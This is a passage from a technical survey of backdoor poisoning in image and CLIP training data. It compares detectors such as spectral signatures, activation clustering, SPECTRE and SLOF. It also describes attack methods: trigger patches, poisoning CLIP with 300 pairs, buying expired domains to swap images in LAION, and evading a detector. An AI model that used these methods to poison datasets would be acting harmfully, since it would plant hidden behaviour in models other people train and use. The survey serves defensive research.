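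Low-frequency triggers resist filtering and compression. When Qiao and colleagues applied eight kinds of filtering and compression to test images, their own trigger had an average success rate of 94.06%, compared with 9.83% for FTrojan. Filtering can also lower accuracy on ordinary images, which fell from 92.91% to 72.23% with even the milder of two blurring filters. A BadNets trigger, which is a visible patch, still worked 92.59% of the time after moderate compression at a JPEG quality setting of 50.

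*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar result for a trigger made of fine alternating squares. Deleting the highest-frequency DCT values suppressed the trigger, but a coarser version largely restored the attack. Anyone who cleans a dataset by deleting one part of the spectrum should therefore expect triggers in another, and can't keep deleting lower frequencies without destroying the images.

Li, Chen and Chen also measured how well a frequency detector trained on one trigger detects another. They designed triggers that survive compression and trained linear classifiers on the Fourier spectrum, a close relative of the DCT. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they trained on actual poisoned images. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass, so guessing gives 50%.

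| Trigger in the training examples | Trigger in the test images | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse checkerboard | Coarse checkerboard | 86.9 |
| Fine checkerboard | Fine checkerboard | 71.0 |
| FTrojan, adapted to compression | FTrojan, adapted to compression | 58.7 |
| Fine checkerboard | Coarse checkerboard | 60.5 |
| Fine checkerboard | FTrojan, adapted to compression | 52.5 |

These figures are far below the 98.5% from 2021, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the images were 64 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues had already found linear classifiers unreliable at such sizes. A larger network trained on a wider range of examples might do better. Still, a classifier trained on one version of a checkerboard did only modestly better than guessing on another version, so a curator shouldn't assume that a detector will recognise new triggers just because they resemble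 old ones.

*Lite-BD* (2026) uses the frequency spectrum to protect a trained model. If a first round of image processing fails to disrupt a suspected trigger, the method removes one frequency band at a time, from low to high, and examines the results. This extends the search to low frequencies, but it requires querying a trained model and doesn't identify the poisoned training images. A trained model's feature representation can help find those images. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and found that triggers that barely change the picture often leave much clearer traces inside the network.

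## Small patches found in a network's internal features

Small bright patches are hard for frequency detectors to find, but a network trained on the poisoned images learns them easily. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) showed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that someone cleaning a dataset can train a network on the suspect images, let it learn the backdoor, and then search its feature representation for the images that share the trigger.

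Their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of its ten labels. They took 250 images of one class, such as planes, painted the same small mark (a pixel, an X or an L) on each in the same place and colour, and added them to the training set labelled "bird". The marked images equalled 5% of the bird class and about 0.5% of the dataset. A ResNet trained on the result classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean network does, but it labelled most marked planes as birds.

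### Why the search fails on pixels

The method finds the direction in which the images of a class vary most, and relies on the poisoned images lying far out along it. It didn't work on raw pixels, even when Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and shifts that normally move the mark around during training.

The likely reason is that the direction of greatest variation separates light pictures from dark ones, because differences in brightness move a picture much farther than repainting one pixel does. For a rough calculation, suppose the overall brightness of photographs varies with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels. Changing all 3,072 values of a picture by 30 moves it 30 × √3,072, or about 1,660. Repainting one pixel changes only three values, and if each changes by 150, the picture moves 150 × √3, or about 260.

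Training changes these proportions. A marked plane looks like a plane apart from the mark, so the network can only label it "bird" by responding strongly to the mark. The network doesn't need to preserve differences that don't help with the labels, such as the exact brightness of the sky. In the later layers, the mark can therefore become one of the largest differences among the images labelled "bird". Tran and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't prove that it always happens.

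### Spectral signatures step by step

The method has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the feature representation R(xᵢ) of each from a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ from each representation. The results form the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction of length 1 along which the rows are most spread out.
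5. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the cleaner expects. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

For example, suppose 20 images have the same label. Along v, the 19 clean images lie at 0 and the poisoned image lies at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean image scores 0.25 and the poisoned image scores 90.25.

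The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the method deletes images from all ten classes. With an expected maximum of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 per class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

Each singular value of M measures the spread in one direction. Adding the marked planes to the clean birds raised the largest value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding marked cars to the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. For the birds, the second and third largest values after poisoning were 1,207 and 1,130, close to the two largest values before poisoning, 1,194 and 1,116. This suggests that the poisoned images added one new direction and left the others nearly unchanged.

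The table shows some of the results with 250 marked images. The last column gives the share of marked images that a network trained on clean data confuses with the target class anyway.

| Marked images | Attack success before cleaning (%) | Marked images left after cleaning | Attack success after retraining (%) | Clean network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
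| Cars labelled "cat" | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ships labelled "frog" | 88.8 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horses labelled "deer" | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Cats labelled "horse" | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The method found more of the marked images when the backdoor was stronger, as expected if the method depends on the network having learned the mark. The 57 marked plane images it missed were too few to plant the backdoor again.

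Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide the poisoned images. The method still removed every marked car labelled "pets" in all the tests they report.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let μ_D be the average representation of the clean images in a class and μ_W that of the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and σ the largest standard deviation that either group has in any direction. The method separates the groups if

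‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

At ε = 5%, the gap between the averages has to be at least √(6/0.05) × σ, or about 11σ. At ε = 0.01%, a rate that matters for web-scale datasets, it has to be about 245σ.

A rare trigger needs a larger gap mainly because the method must first find the direction that separates the two groups. The poisoned images add ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When 5% of the images are poisoned and the gap is 11σ, the added variance is about 5.7σ², well above the natural variance of at most σ² in any direction. When 0.01% are poisoned, the added variance only reaches σ² at a gap of 100σ. A far smaller gap would be enough to tell the groups apart if the direction were already known.

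The rest of the required gap arises because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The inequality allows up to 5% of a group to lie more than 4.5σ from its average, whereas in a normal distribution 5% lie more than about 2σ away.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the published figures suggest it is far too strict. Tran and colleagues don't state how many marked images their singular values include, but they needed 500 for these two triggers to work reliably, so this estimate assumes 500. With 500 marked planes among 5,500 images, the class average moves by one-eleventh of the gap between the marked and clean averages. It moved by 6.19, so the gap is about 68. The clean birds have a standard deviation (σ) of 1,194/√5,000, or about 17, in their most variable direction, which makes the gap about 4σ. For the cats and cars it is about 5.6σ. The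 condition requires 8.1σ at this poisoning rate, yet cleaning left only 7 marked planes and no marked cars in what appear to be the same two experiments.

A shared trigger contributes to the gap because it moves all the poisoned images the same way. If it shifts 250 representations by 12σ in one direction, their average also shifts by 12σ, which satisfies the condition at 5%. If it shifts them equally far but in unrelated directions, the average shifts by only 12σ/√250, or about 0.8σ. Only the effect on the features has to be shared, so different pixel patterns can still produce a gap if they shift the representations in similar directions. Some attacks are designed to keep the gap small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports tests in which spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

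The method can also fail when a trigger is too common. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, put a white 3 × 3 patch on 1%, 5% and 10% of all CIFAR-10 training images and gave them the same false label. The AUC of spectral signatures fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then to 0.545, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time at the highest rate. Tamang had no explanation for the drop, but it can be explained using the calculation by Tran and colleagues. On average, clean images lie at ε times the gap from the class average, and poisoned ones lie on the opposite side at 1 − ε times the gap. At the highest rate, half of the target class was poisoned, so the two distances were equal, and squaring the projections removed the difference in sign. The direction v is easy to find in this case, so a plot of the projections before squaring would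 probably show two separate groups.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups within a class instead of one suspicious direction. They record the last hidden layer of the trained network, reduce each representation to ten numbers, and use k-means to divide the images of each class into two clusters. K-means always returns two clusters, so the next step is to decide whether either one is poisoned. The researchers propose three tests:

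- **Retraining:** Leave out one cluster, train a new network, and see how it classifies the missing images. If it gives most of them some label other than their own, they are probably poisoned.
- **Size:** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30. When the researchers poisoned 15% of a class, the split was typically 85/15.
- **Fit:** Calculate a silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.

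Retraining worked best. For each cluster, the researchers divided the number of images that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

They also compared features with pixels on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the features gave an F1 score of nearly 100%, while clustering the pixels gave 15.8%. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. In another test, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added marked 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The clusters still separated poisoned digits from clean ones, with an F1 score of 99.7%. The researchers suspect this worked because the network never had to distinguish 7s from 8s in the merged class, but did have to distinguish all the digits in it from 4s.

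Clustering avoids the problem of equal distances in a half-poisoned class, but it has a similar difficulty with rare triggers. K-means splits the data to minimize the variance within clusters. If the clean features follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, cutting them down the middle reduces this variance by about 0.64σ². Splitting off a poisoned fraction ε reduces it by ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap between the clean and poisoned means. When 5% of the images are poisoned, the gap therefore has to exceed about 3.7σ for k-means to separate them.

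The rule for choosing the poisoned cluster can also fail. Tamang's program flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. It found 91.6% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate and 96.0% at 5%, but at 10% it flagged nothing in any of the five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 3% or more of the dataset in two of five runs that differed only in their random seed.

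A newer method relies on compactness instead of size. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, study a model that learns a series of tasks from untrusted data. They split each class's images into two clusters and treat the more compact one as suspicious, because a shared trigger may pull images together while clean images remain diverse. They keep the whole class if the smaller cluster has more than 35% of the images, unless the class is over 1.5 times its normal size. That exception would have applied in Tamang's test, where false labels doubled the target class. Compactness can be misleading because near-identical clean photographs also form a compact cluster. Lin and colleagues try to correct the labels of suspicious images and return the reliable images to training, rather than discarding them all.

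The older methods are also still used as parts of larger systems. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each uses spectral signatures and activation clustering to pick out suspicious images, then trains a small image generator to imitate them. The server uses the generated images to make the model unlearn the trigger.

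### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures fail when clean images vary more in some other direction than poisoned images vary in the direction that distinguishes them. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by whitening the features, or rescaling them so that clean images vary equally in every direction.

Suppose clean images have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and a trigger shifts 5% of the class by 12 in direction B. The variance is 100 along A and 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12², or about 7.8, along B. Spectral signatures pick A and miss the trigger. Dividing each direction by its clean standard deviation reduces the variance along A to 1 but leaves it at 7.8 along B, so B now has the larger variance.

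The cleaner doesn't know which images are clean, and whitening by the variance of all the images would reduce B to 1 as well. SPECTRE therefore estimates the average and covariance of the clean majority using robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small poisoned group. The estimate needs many more images than dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class and the representations have 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to at most about 100 dimensions.

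SPECTRE's final score weights directions by how much their variance exceeds the clean level, so several unusual directions can contribute. It is a compromise between two simpler scores. One is an image's squared distance from the average, which counts every direction, including many unrelated to the trigger. The other is its squared projection onto the top direction, which misses triggers spread over several directions.

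Hayase and colleagues tested this on images of trucks that had a small mark added and were labelled "deer". For the last row of the table, they marked one pixel in half of the truck images and a different pixel in the other half, then marked both pixels in the test images.

| Marked trucks | Attack success, no cleaning (%) | Spectral signatures (%) | Clustering (%) | SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
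| 500, one pixel | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250, one pixel | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125, one pixel | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| 500, two pixels | 98.7 | 91.4 | 90.1 | 0.0 |

With 125 trucks, the older methods made the backdoor stronger because they mostly deleted genuine deer images, which raised the poisoned share of the class. The last row shows that these detectors work less well when a trigger is split in two, just as averaging works less well when several watermarks are mixed.

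With 250 trucks, spectral signatures did much worse than Tran and colleagues reported. Some of their triggers were larger than one pixel, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison also puts clustering at a disadvantage, because Hayase and colleagues had it delete a random selection of images from the poisoned cluster. This removes few poisoned images unless nearly all the images in the cluster are poisoned.

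SPECTRE still requires an estimate of how many images are poisoned, but it finds the target class by itself. It did so correctly in every test where the attack worked more than a third of the time.

### Extracting the trigger

All three methods list suspicious images but do not show what those images have in common. The variance-based method of Aseervatham and colleagues recovers the trigger and then searches for it, so a person can look at the pattern and judge whether it is a logo or an attack.

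The program's small networks have only one or two convolutional layers, so they can learn a patch but are poor at recognising real objects. The 20 images of each class that such a network classifies most confidently are therefore likely to be poisoned. For those images, the program calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's confidence in the label. If the most influential pixel matters about as much in the images that the network classifies least confidently, the program treats the class as clean.

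For the remaining classes, the program keeps the pixels that are influential and unusually constant across the 20 images. It averages the images at those pixels to get the candidate trigger. If the candidate changes the network's predictions on other classes, the program trains its detector on images of those classes, with and without the candidate added at random opacities. The detector takes maps of each pixel's influence as input instead of the images, which improved its performance.

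Aseervatham and colleagues compared their method with three others, using triggers on 10% of the training images:

- **SCAn** separates each representation into a part typical of the class and a remainder, and looks for classes that contain two groups. It assumes that the remainder varies in the same way in every class.
- **AGPD** compares how the network's activations respond to changes for different images.
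- **ABL** looks for images that the network learns unusually well, as measured by a very low loss.

SCAn and AGPD also received ten clean images per class. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset and attack | Variance-based | SCAn | AGPD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one target class, opaque | 99.3 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 81.0 |
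| CIFAR-10, one target class, 10% opacity | 93.3 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes, opaque | 93.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes, 10% opacity | 56.2 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 14.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one target class, opaque | 99.0 | 97.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, all classes, opaque | 66.5 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 43.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, all classes, 10% opacity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 |

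SCAn works very well when the attacker targets one class but fails when every class is a target, probably because it then has no normal classes for comparison. The variance-based method does poorly when faint triggers affect all classes. At 10% opacity, the pixels under the trigger keep 0.9², or 81%, of their normal variance. This 19% reduction is hard to notice because a variance estimated from 20 images typically has an error of about 32%. At 50% opacity, only a quarter of the variance remains.

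### A 2026 benchmark

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, tests its own method against eight earlier detectors, including SPECTRE, SCAn and AGPD, on twelve attacks and three datasets. The SCR method averaged a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2% on each dataset. All eight earlier detectors found fewer poisoned images on average, even though the researchers gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. Models retrained on data cleaned with SCR had an average attack success rate below 1%.

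SCR needs a clean reference set, with 30 images per class by default. It reconstructs each suspect image's representation as a weighted average of clean ones from the same class, then subtracts this reconstruction from the original. For example, clean images of birds on water can reproduce most of the unusual features of another such image, but no mixture of clean bird images reproduces the effect of a trigger. SCR then checks whether many of the remainders in a class are shifted in the same direction. An unusual photograph may leave a large remainder, but that remainder is unlikely to have the same direction as hundreds of others.

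In the main comparison, Yang, Huang and colleagues included only attacks that worked more than 80% of the time, which are probably the easiest to detect. SCR assumes a single target class, because it compares each class's shift with those of the other classes. An attack on all classes, like the one that defeated SCAn, could therefore be a problem for it.

The reference images may themselves be poisoned without the cleaner knowing. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which five defences that rely on such images all failed once slightly under 1% of the reference images were poisoned. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images when the attacker had altered the features but left the labels correct. Methods such as spectral signatures and activation clustering use no verified images, but according to Han and colleagues they tend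 to discard a lot of clean data.

Poisoned images are sometimes easier to detect in the features of a separately trained network than in those of the poisoned network. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies backdoors that an attacker plants by changing only labels, and tests the same four detectors on the features of different networks. Every detector was close to useless on the poisoned network's own features. On the features of DINOv2, which was trained separately, one detector improved by about 0.7 on a precision score that runs from 0 to 1. The training images contain no trigger for training to amplify, and the poisoned network has learned to fit the false labels. If a truck is labelled as a deer, a network that never saw that label still represents it as a truck, so it stands out from the actual deer.

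## Poisoned pairs in a web-scale image and caption dataset

The detectors in the previous section examine a dataset one label at a time, but most images on the web come with captions instead of labels. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) altered 0.01% of the image and caption pairs used to train a model, which was enough to plant a backdoor in it. Chen and colleagues had backdoored a classifier with noise-blended faces at a similar rate, roughly 0.02%, but clean-label attacks on classifiers had typically needed about 1%. Altering 1% of the largest web datasets would mean changing millions of images, so the lower rate makes the attack practical.

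### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder f turns a picture into a feature representation, and the text encoder g turns a caption into a list of numbers of the same length. For each batch of N pairs, the training program adjusts both networks so that every picture's list is more similar to its own caption's than to those of the other captions in the batch. The loss for picture xⱼ with caption tⱼ is

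−log [ exp(sim(f(xⱼ), g(tⱼ))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(f(xⱼ), g(tₖ))/τ) ]

Here sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The number τ, which CLIP also learns, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the batch in the same way.

For example, suppose a batch has two pairs and τ is 0.1. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other caption, the fraction in brackets is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Moving the picture closer to its own caption or farther from the other caption lowers the loss.

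A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the caption most similar to the picture.

### Why 300 pairs can be enough

Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 images in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They added a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of each image and gave the images captions from elsewhere in the dataset that mentioned the attacker's target, such as a basketball. The trained model assigned the attacker's label to about half of the test images with the patch, and its accuracy on ordinary images was not measurably lower.

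With batches of 1,024 pairs, only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned pair. But training made 30 passes through the data, so it used poisoned pairs 9,000 times. Each time, the patch was the best clue to the caption, because the rest of the image was unrelated to the caption. Training could also have lowered the loss by changing how the text encoder represents the captions. To prevent this, the attackers used many different captions, which makes it easier for the model to learn one response to the patch than a new response to every caption.

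In the poisoned model, pairs of pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. The patch largely determined a picture's position in the feature representation.

The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset's size from 50,000 pairs to three million, which hardly changed the strength of the backdoor. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened only in datasets of two million pairs or more. Collecting more clean data is therefore a poor defence, at least at these sizes. Using a larger model doesn't help either. A network with one million weights never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

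Placing the patch in a fixed corner worked better when there were fewer than 300 poisoned images. With more, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a test image. An attacker with enough images therefore has a good reason to vary the patch's position, which also makes the patch harder to find by averaging pixels.

### Buying expired domains

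The attacker still has to get the altered images into somebody's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that anyone who can pay for a domain name could do this. Datasets such as LAION's contain only links and captions, so each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, someone else can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. The captions in the dataset don't change, so an attacker looks for addresses whose captions already mention the target.

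The researchers checked which domains had expired by August 2022 and what they would cost. The last two columns of the table give minimum values.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | On expired domains (%) | Available for $1,000 (%) | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 10 |
| CC3M | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 29 |
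| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51 | 0.61 | 7 |

An attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $1,000 to control about 200,000 images in LAION-400M. Controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, control of 0.1% of its images was already available for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection of links.

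Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, sending back an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and keeping the original captions. The trained model gave one chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the attack made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger. Changing the result for a single picture takes fewer poisoned pairs than a backdoor does, and Carlini and Terzis had already done it 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in three million.

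The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. The only match in CC3M belonged to a domain trader who returned an advertisement for every image. They found nothing that looked malicious in the thousands of LAION-400M domains they sampled.

The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. The dataset's publisher lists a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any file that doesn't match. The publishers of six of the ten datasets in the study added hashes after the researchers contacted them, but three datasets released later had none.

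A strict check also discards pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed. Nine months after LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its images differed measurably from the originals when compared using CLIP, so exact matching could discard almost half the dataset. Hashes also can't catch pictures that were poisoned before the publisher found them, so someone cleaning the data still needs a way to detect poisoned images.

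### Looking for isolated images

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, look for pictures that are unusually far from their neighbours in the feature representation. Their method has five steps:

1. Train CLIP on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the representations of all its pictures and captions.
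3. For each picture q, find the k nearest neighbours among the other pictures and the captions in the batch. The standard setting is k = 16. The distance to the farthest of these neighbours is k-dist(q).
4. Compare this distance with the same distance for each neighbour.
5. Repeat until every picture has a score, then delete the pictures with the highest scores.

The score in step 4 is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF:

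SLOFₖ(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q)/k-dist(o)

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. A picture in an evenly populated region scores about 1, and an isolated picture near a crowded region scores much higher.

For example, suppose k is 2 and five pictures lie on a line, with clean ones at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a poisoned one at 10. The poisoned picture's two nearest neighbours are at 3 and 2, so its k-dist is 8. Those neighbours have k-dists of 2 and 1, which gives the poisoned picture a score of ½ × (8/2 + 8/1) = 6. The clean picture at 1 scores ½ × (1/2 + 1/1) = 0.75.

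With two more poisoned pictures at 10.5 and 11, the nearest neighbours of the one at 10 are both poisoned, and its score falls to 1.5. The clean picture at 0 scores 2, so the detector would delete it before the poisoned one at 10.

The researchers score pictures in random batches because searching the whole dataset would take too much computation, but the batches also help to keep poisoned pictures apart. A dataset of 2.3 million images with a poisoning rate of 0.01% contains about 230 poisoned pictures, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture could all be poisoned too. A batch of 2,048 contains an average of only 0.2 poisoned pictures, so a poisoned picture is usually the only one in its batch. Rare triggers are harder to detect with spectral signatures, which need a wider gap between poisoned and clean pictures when fewer pictures are poisoned.

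The detector worked at much higher poisoning rates than this reasoning predicts. It should have started to fail when a batch had more than 16 poisoned pictures, a rate of about 0.8%. The AUC for the patch was 0.9987 at 5%, or about 100 poisoned pictures per batch, and fell to 0.63 at 10%. Raising k to 256 restored it to 0.9999. Even without comparing neighbours, k-dist separated poisoned from clean pictures almost perfectly at 5%. The poisoned pictures were evidently still farther from one another than clean pictures are from their neighbours.

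### How well the detector works

Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested the method on CC3M with two image encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 (a transformer that divides a picture into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels). They used poisoning rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. The table shows results for SLOF.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success (%) | ResNet-50: AUC | ViT-B/16: attack success (%) | ViT-B/16: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
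| Patch, false captions | 100.0 | 0.9986 | 99.8 | 0.9642 |
| Patch, original captions (clean-label) | 95.0 | 0.9710 | 19.0 | 0.7148 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 75.9 | 0.9988 | 95.8 | 0.8843 |
| Slight warping | 83.8 | 0.9985 | 12.2 | 0.9659 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 0.9874 | 36.2 | 0.8616 |

With ResNet-50, finding 95% of the patched pictures meant also flagging 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,750 clean pictures for about 220 poisoned ones.

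The detector did worst on the clean-label attack, which puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already mention the target, a banana. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) suggests that when poisoned pictures also show the target, the model learns the trigger and the ordinary content together, which mixes the poisoned pictures with clean pictures of the same thing. With ViT-B/16 the AUC was only about 0.7, although the attack worked just 19% of the time. Whoever cleans the data can use ResNet-50 for detection instead, then train any other model on the cleaned data.

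Detectors built for classifiers did less well. ABL, which relies on low losses, had an AUC of 0.28 on the ResNet-50 patch attack. In CLIP training, the loss for a pair depends partly on which other pairs are in the batch. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of a picture that produces the same output. It scored 0.97 on the patch attack but 0.49 on the clean-label version, no better than guessing.

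To test cleaning, Huang, Erfani and colleagues scored the pairs with a variant of SLOF that adjusts for the number of directions in which nearby data vary, deleted the 10% with the highest scores, and trained a new model. The patch's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Accuracy was low even before cleaning because the dataset is small by CLIP's standards. Two harder attacks remained partly effective. A photo filter used as a trigger worked 9.6% of the time, and the three triggers with several targets worked 15.0% of the time.

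The researchers had only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs because many links had expired. Deleting 10% therefore removed about 230,000 pairs, of which at most about 230 had the patch. The deletion removed roughly 1,000 clean pairs for each poisoned one. Deleting 1%, or about 23,000 pairs, would have been enough for the patch.

Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, not counting the time to train the first model. That training takes about 100 processor-hours, or 25 hours on the same four processors, and whoever cleans the dataset then has to train a second model on the remaining data. The method takes much less compute for someone who already has a model trained on the suspect data.

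An attacker who knows about the detector could try to make poisoned pictures look less isolated. The researchers simulated this by adding the SLOF score of poisoned pictures to the training loss, which required control over training that a real attacker wouldn't have. The detector's AUC rose to 1. The researchers argue that an attacker can't prepare for every random batch, but they tested only this one evasion method.

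### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison, then looked through the highest-scoring pictures. Many were placeholders with a message that the image was no longer available. Their captions still described the missing pictures, so these pairs were useless for training. This probably partly explains why deleting 10% of the dataset did so little harm.

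They also found 798 very similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate at which the patch attack had worked. Nobody is known to have planted them. They probably form a dense group in the whole dataset, but a random batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one on average, so they look isolated within a batch.

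To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers adapted the method from *Neural Cleanse*. They searched for a mask m and a pattern Δ that, when stamped on any picture, would bring its representation close to that of the cake caption. They favoured small masks and smooth patterns, and started the search from one of the cake pictures.

They did this for two models. The pattern recovered from a model they had trained on CC3M worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. The pattern recovered from a public model trained on CC12M, a larger collection, worked on 98.92%. The public model came from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and anyone who downloaded it also got the accidental backdoor.

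A search like this can sometimes find a pattern that fools a network even if the training data contained no trigger. As a check, the researchers ran it twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the resulting patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images. The comparison supports their explanation but isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random values instead of a picture of a shark. Deleting the 798 pictures, training again and repeating the search would have been a stronger test.

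Removing near-duplicates would probably have eliminated most of the cakes, since the pictures themselves are similar.

### Comparing pictures with captions across a dataset

Training a model on poisoned data to find the poison takes a lot of compute, so other filters use existing models. A common one uses a public CLIP model to compute the similarity between each picture and its caption, then deletes the pairs with the lowest values. This works well against false captions but poorly against attackers who keep the captions plausible.

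Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, start from the fact that a few poisoned pairs can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. Each pair may look normal, but the group has to share something, such as a phrase or a link between two subjects. TraceGuard looks for signs of this with six measurements, using public image and text encoders and the ten nearest neighbours of each pair:

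- Two measurements of neighbour support. One finds the pictures nearest to a given picture and checks how similar their captions are to its own. The other starts from the caption and compares the pictures.
- Neighbour disagreement, which moves from a pair to its picture neighbours and then to their caption neighbours, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how much the two results differ.
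- The support gap, which is large when a pair closely resembles its neighbours in one medium but not in the other.
- The frequency of the caption's most common phrase in the dataset.
- The erasure gain, or how much better the caption matches the captions of similar pictures after one phrase is deleted.

For example, a picture of a dog with a caption about a banana has low neighbour support because its nearest pictures mostly have captions about dogs. Deleting "banana" from the caption raises the support.

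TraceGuard combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%. To choose how much to delete, it computes c for each candidate share p of the dataset, where c is the average count inside the selected group minus the average outside it. It picks the p with the highest value of p(c − 2). For example, if c is 3.16 for the top 5% and 2.33 for the top 10%, the values are 0.058 and 0.033, so it selects the top 5%. It then checks whether the selected pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, or whether a few pairs stand out sharply in one measurement. In either case, it may replace the selection with a different group.

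The researchers compared this with three other filters on 19 attacks. VDC uses a model that processes both images and text to check whether each image matches its caption. The table shows the percentage of poisoned pairs that each filter removed in five of the attacks, and the average over all 19.

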